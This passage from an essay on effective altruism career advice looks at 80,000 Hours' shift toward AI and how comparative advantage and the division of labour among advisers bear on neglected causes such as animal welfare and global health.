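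Some animal advocates have adopted this argument. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that AI goes well for people and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance that it also goes well for animals. The chance that it goes well for both is only 49 per cent. These advocates want AI companies to train their systems to take animals' interests seriously, and offer their experience of corporate campaigning in return for help from safety researchers. Anthropic already lists animal welfare among the things its AI model Claude should consider. One advocate's team found that Claude scored better than rival models on animal welfare. The advocate at first attributed the result to Anthropic's mention of animal welfare, but later thought its general approach to teaching values was a more likely cause.

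Some of these advocates go further and want most of the movement's money to go to projects with a clear account of how they make AI better for animals. The yearly-chance model alone doesn't support this. The hen campaign in the example kept 53 per cent of its value, so a project aimed at AI would have to do at least that much good in expectation, and nobody has measured what such projects achieve.

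MacAskill's shares are less drastic, but they could still reduce the room for the older causes. If 30 per cent of a course covers the new topics and the four established causes share the rest equally, global health and animal welfare get 17.5 per cent each. AI safety and the new topics, most of which are also about AI, get 47.5 per cent together. Under his figures for people, 85 per cent stay in the established causes for now, but most of them could be working on AI safety. MacAskill doesn't want everyone to work on the transition, and says people should decide for themselves where they can do the most good.

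It may also become harder to tell whether the other causes are shrinking. *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI doesn't fit neatly into global health, animal welfare or existential risk. Someone who lobbies AI companies on behalf of hens could count as working on AI or on animals. If a survey counts every such job under both headings, animal welfare could appear to be growing while its ordinary campaigns lose staff.

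Whether advisers still recommend other causes depends on how they judge them. Malaria nets easily qualify if the question is whether a programme will still do good when AI arrives, because they do most of their good within three years, but they don't qualify if the question is how the programme helps AI go well. 80,000 Hours asks the second question in most of its new work, which widens its advice within AI but leaves little for a graduate who wants to prevent malaria.

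## Comparative advantage and the division of labour

Defenders of 80,000 Hours often say that one adviser can concentrate on AI while others cover the remaining causes, so a graduate who wants to prevent malaria can ask somebody else for advice. They argue that a community should work this way because organisations, like people, achieve more when they specialise. The argument depends on comparative advantage, an idea from economics about who should do which job.

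### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good a year in AI or 4 in animal welfare, while Ben would do 6 in AI or 5 in animal welfare. Each field has one vacancy. Together they do 15 units a year if Ana takes the AI job and Ben takes the animal welfare job, but only 10 if they swap.

Ben would do slightly more good in AI than in animal welfare. He should still leave the AI job to Ana, because he gives up only 1 unit by moving to animal welfare, while she would give up 6. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in animal welfare, meaning that he is relatively better at it compared with other people. This can be true even if Ana is better at both jobs. If she could do 7 units in animal welfare, Ben should still take that job, because 10 + 5 is more than 7 + 6.

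Now suppose there are two AI vacancies, and filling one does not make the other less useful. Ana and Ben should both work on AI, where they produce 16 units in total, and leave the animal welfare job empty. But Ben should go back to animal welfare if crowding cuts his AI output by more than a sixth. If his output is halved because Ana has taken the best project, for example, he adds only 3 units and the total falls to 13.

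Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it justifies spreading people out only if returns diminish or somebody has to fill particular posts. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives an example from within one cause. A biologist with experience of activism should normally research meat substitutes and leave activism to others. But if there were plenty of such researchers and too few activists, even the biologist should become an activist.

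The same reasoning applies to larger groups. As more people work on AI and work there becomes less valuable, the people with the lowest ratio of AI output to animal welfare output should leave first. That ratio is 2.5 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben, so Ben should leave once a unit of AI work has lost a sixth of its value, and Ana only once it has lost three-fifths.

Employers do some of this sorting. If Ana and Ben both apply for the only AI job, the employer will probably choose Ana. The community gets its 15 units only if Ben then takes the animal welfare job. If he has heard only about AI careers and keeps applying for them, it gets 10, and the loss from one-sided advice is the 5 units he would have produced in animal welfare.

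### How 80,000 Hours has said people should share out roles

80,000 Hours has itself put forward much of this argument. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, its co-founder Todd (2017) warned effective altruists not to overlook coordination and encouraged them to specialise. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains when people should take a different job from the one that would look best if they ignored everyone else.

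For comparative advantage to guide career choice, either each extra worker in a role must add less than the last, or the roles must depend on one another, as event organisers depend on people who can publicise events. Other people must also respond to what you do. If Ben will take the only AI job whatever happens, Ana should take the animal welfare job, even though together they then achieve 5 units less than they could. The advice matters most when people's skills don't match those the community needs. 80,000 Hours thinks these conditions all hold in effective altruism, at least to some degree.

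80,000 Hours once used this method to choose its own leader. Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, although he might have had more impact as a donor if Matt's abilities were left out of the comparison. The decision was unusually easy because the two knew each other and were comparing the same two roles.

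Another of its examples has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. A Carlie can do 3 units of direct work or earn $4 to give away, while a Dave can do 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who do 90 units of direct work. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for everyone else, but the group does only 60 units. The Daves should therefore be the donors, even though the Carlies would earn twice as much.

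However, everyone in that example could be working on AI. An adviser could recruit the right mix of researchers, managers and donors for AI safety without sending anyone to another cause, such as animal welfare. This kind of specialisation is a good defence against the complaint that AI advice suits only programmers, but not against the complaint that it neglects other causes.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, parts of which date from 2017, does deal with causes. It recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out how many people each should have, and then ask what they personally can do to bring the community closer to that. It offers a rough ideal:

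| Where people would work | Share of the community |
|---|---|
| The most effective cause | 40% |
| The next one or two causes | 23% |
| Neglected causes that might turn out to be the best | 15% |
| Research comparing causes | 12% |
| Causes with a high chance of success | 10% |

80,000 Hours warns that any of these figures could move by ten points or more. It assumed that everybody agrees which cause is best when it estimated them, and it expects disagreement to widen the spread. Besides diminishing returns, it gives weight to learning about unfamiliar causes, keeping the goodwill of people with other priorities, and having some successes that outsiders can recognise. It thinks global health and factory farming are perhaps the best places to find those successes.

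The 40 per cent target is for the community as a whole, not for each adviser. If 18 per cent of members still worked on AI, as in 2019, a community of 1,000 could send roughly its next 370 recruits into AI work before reaching the target.

The new strategy is harder to reconcile with the two rows about exploration, which together make up 27 per cent. 80,000 Hours guessed that too few people were doing this work, and it has since largely stopped investigating careers outside AI. Others would have to do more exploration for the community to move towards this ideal.

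The article also corrects a common way of calculating what a recruit achieves. People often subtract the good that somebody else would have done in the same job, but forget that the other person is now free to do something different:

value of taking a job = value of the job − value that would have happened anyway + value of what the other person does instead

Suppose an AI job is worth 10 units of good and there is an 80 per cent chance that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken it. The recruit adds an expected 2 units by doing the job. If the other candidate would do 7 units of good elsewhere, the recruit adds another 0.8 × 7, or 5.6, by freeing them to do so, for a total of 7.6. Even an adviser who cares mainly about AI should therefore want unsuccessful applicants to have other useful work to do.

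### Which adviser should do what

80,000 Hours was specialising well before 2025. In a 2020 post, it listed people it couldn't serve well, including those interested in global health or factory farming, those who wanted advice in other languages, and those over 35 or under 20. It spoke to only about a fifth of applicants for its one-to-one advice. It hoped other groups would fill the gaps, and two had recently started, one for undergraduates and one for animal advocates.

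Two forum users reached opposite conclusions from this kind of reasoning after 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy. One argued that somebody should give career advice across causes and that 80,000 Hours, as the obvious candidate, should keep doing so. The other replied that somebody also had to give excellent advice on AI careers immediately, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could.

Both could be right about its abilities, since one organisation can be better than everyone else at two things. As with Ana, the important question is where the most good would be lost without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80,000 Hours would do 100 units of good by advising on AI or 60 by advising on all causes, and that another organisation would do the other job.

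| What the other organisation could do | Total if 80,000 Hours takes AI | Total if 80,000 Hours takes all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units on AI, 30 on all causes | 130 | 70 |
| 60 units on AI, 10 on all causes | 110 | 120 |

In both rows, 80,000 Hours is the better adviser on both subjects, but in the second row it should leave AI to another adviser. In practice, the choice depends on which kind of adviser is easier to build. AI safety already has donors, courses and fellowships that could support a new careers service. General advice depends more on the trust of people who haven't chosen a cause, and the first forum user thought 80,000 Hours was especially well suited to giving it because of its history and brand. When another user suggested a separate organisation for AI careers, staff objected mainly that a cause-neutral adviser should put the most pressing problems first, and added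 that creating a new organisation would take a lot of time.

### How large the alternatives are

Nick Laing, who objected to the tone of the 2025 announcement, called the other advisers "minnows". How the organisations compare in size depends on what one measures. The figures in this table cover slightly different periods, and each organisation counts career changes in its own way.

| | 80,000 Hours | Probably Good | Animal Advocacy Careers |
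|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10.4 million spent in 2024 | Grant to expand, late 2024 | $1.5 million over three years from 2025 |
| Audience | 562,500 newsletter subscribers; 6.6 million website visits in 2024 | | 27,500 supporters by late 2024 |
| Job listings | About 5,500 in 2024 | | Over 1,000 by the end of 2024 |
| Known moves into new roles | 142 through its job board in 2024 | More than 85 in about 18 months to May 2026 | 26 in 2024 |

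80,000 Hours thus spent about 20 times as much in 2024 as Animal Advocacy Careers received per year from an Open Philanthropy grant, which Longterm Wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers* lists as lasting three years. The 80,000 Hours newsletter had about 20 times as many subscribers as Animal Advocacy Careers had supporters. The gap in known career moves is much narrower. Animal Advocacy Careers (2025) counted 26, compared with 142 from the 80,000 Hours job board. However, the 80,000 Hours total includes fellowships as well as jobs, and 80,000 Hours thinks it may have missed up to two-thirds of its placements.

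Probably Good, which advises on several causes, has grown fastest. It got what it called an ambitious grant from Coefficient Giving, and its 85 career transitions were 17 times the number in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five in that period. One reader asked how many of the 85 would have happened anyway, which is a fair question about all of these counts. In *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025), Probably Good reported that it had roughly doubled its advising capacity since relaunching the service that year. It launched a much improved job board in April 2026. This growth shows that a smaller adviser can expand quickly once it has money. It doesn't show that funders respond when a large adviser withdraws, because the grant came before 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy.

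Extra funding for career advice may achieve less in animal advocacy. Animal Advocacy Careers' job board has listed a steady 600 to 700 nonprofit jobs since 2021, although the organisation had expected the number to grow every year. If it reached ten times as many people, most would compete for the same jobs. It has therefore begun looking for useful jobs in government and large food companies, as well as encouraging people to donate.

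Other advisers divide the work by audience. Open Philanthropy has funded High Impact Medicine to advise doctors, High Impact Professionals to advise mid-career professionals, and Probably Good mainly to reach students. Some of these organisations are tiny; High Impact Professionals ran its 2025 programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, plus volunteers.

One funder is partly responsible for this division of labour. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded all the smaller advisers named here and was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours as of 2023. That helps it avoid paying two groups to do the same thing. But if it lost interest in a cause, the people advising on that cause could lose much of their income at once, even if they worked for different organisations.

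### Is career advice a natural monopoly?

Critics worried about the dominance of 80,000 Hours long before it narrowed its focus. In anonymous criticisms that 80,000 Hours published in 2020, one contributor said it had "kind of cornered the market" in career advice for effective altruists, and feared that people took its advice as gospel. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor.

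In the 2025 discussion, a forum user called Rocky argued that newer groups couldn't soon match 80,000 Hours' thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and trust. Rocky wanted the organisation to keep at least a lean version of its general service and launch the AI work under another name.

Another commenter answered that anyone can offer career advice, so new suppliers should appear if advisers, readers and funders all want advice on other causes. The commenter contrasted this with the EA Forum and university groups, which are close to natural monopolies, services that one supplier can provide more easily than several, because a second forum would only split the conversation. The commenter thought that whoever runs such a service has a duty to share it. For career advice, the commenter's main regret was that 80,000 Hours hadn't given new suppliers more notice.

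This argument is convincing for one-to-one advice, because each call takes up an adviser's time, so two organisations with ten advisers each can help about as many people as one with twenty. It is less convincing for reaching people. 80,000 Hours says an extra user of its website, job board or videos costs it approximately nothing, and large organisations tend to have an advantage in services with high starting costs and almost no cost per extra user. In the two and a half years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing, more than three times the latest grant to Animal Advocacy Careers. It then decided that its advertisements weren't attracting enough promising people for the money, so a rival might do better to find a cheaper way to reach people than to copy it.

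Other organisations also need to know that there is a gap in careers advice before they can fill it. One forum user wanted 80,000 Hours to change its branding because people might assume it was covering careers in global health. Staff planned to keep presenting it as a cause-neutral organisation with strong opinions. That may bring more people to AI, but funders who think 80,000 Hours is a general careers service may be slower to fund another.

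80,000 Hours can easily share its audience with other causes, even though that audience is hard for others to replicate. *Doing good together* recommends giving up a small benefit when others would gain a lot. In its example, you value one option at 11 and another at 10, while other people value them at 10 and 30, so you should usually choose the second. By that standard, 80,000 Hours should keep listing jobs in other causes, because it says that adding them takes little away from its search for AI jobs. The case for writing a new article about malaria careers is weaker, because that takes much more away from the AI work.

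80,000 Hours could also refer people to other advisers. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls. Including a referral to Probably Good in each rejection would take very little effort, though Probably Good would need to be able to handle the extra demand. One listener suggested letting other groups release episodes on the 80,000 Hours podcast channel, provided that its staff could turn down any below their standard. Either change would help smaller advisers reach more people than they have the resources to reach on their own.

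### What a specialist can't see

To place Ben well, somebody has to know that he would do 6 units in AI and 5 in animal welfare. An AI adviser may learn only the first number, and an animal advocacy adviser only the second. Each could truthfully tell him that he would do valuable work in their field, but neither would know that he should leave AI to Ana. He may follow the adviser he meets first, usually the one with the larger audience.

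80,000 Hours has long recognised part of this problem, noting that people can judge personal fit by comparing themselves with others in one field, but that judging comparative advantage requires knowing how well other members of the community would do in all the options they are considering. In ordinary markets, prices convey some of this information, but no price measures how much good a job does. High salaries at AI companies reflect what customers and investors will pay for, which may have little to do with reducing risk.

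Even in AI, its speciality, 80,000 Hours knows of only some of the people available. It wrote in an August 2026 job advertisement that roughly half the people eventually hired for roles it had searched for were never in its database. It presumably knows less about who would make a good malaria researcher, and is likely to learn less about this the longer it concentrates on AI.

Advisers can also misread the effects of their own programmes. Animal Advocacy Careers ran a randomised trial of its advice calls and its online course, and concluded after six months that they worked about equally well. Because the course was cheaper, the organisation stopped the calls for a year. It later found that the calls were more likely to have a major influence on people's careers. If six months was too short to compare two programmes in one cause, no adviser should be confident about how best to distribute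 people across all causes.

An adviser doesn't need to know the exact ideal share to judge whether more people should work on AI, though. Suppose the ideal is between 30 and 50 per cent. If 18 per cent of the community works on AI, sending more people there is clearly right, but if 35 per cent does, the adviser can't tell. The 18 per cent figure is seven years old, and thousands of people have heard the advice since, so the present share could be below 30 per cent or between 30 and 50 per cent.

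It also matters where the recruits come from. 80,000 Hours describes itself as "somewhat, but not mostly" an adviser for effective altruists, and its audience is now much wider than the movement. If it persuades a management consultant who would never have considered animal welfare to work on AI, no other cause loses anything. The best defence of its specialisation applies to people like the consultant, and less well to a student who arrives wanting to do good and would have been happy in any of several causes.

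Advisers could find out which kind of person they are talking to by asking every applicant what they would do if nobody in AI hired them. Advisers would also find some people like Ben, whom they could introduce to someone who knows about jobs in animal welfare.
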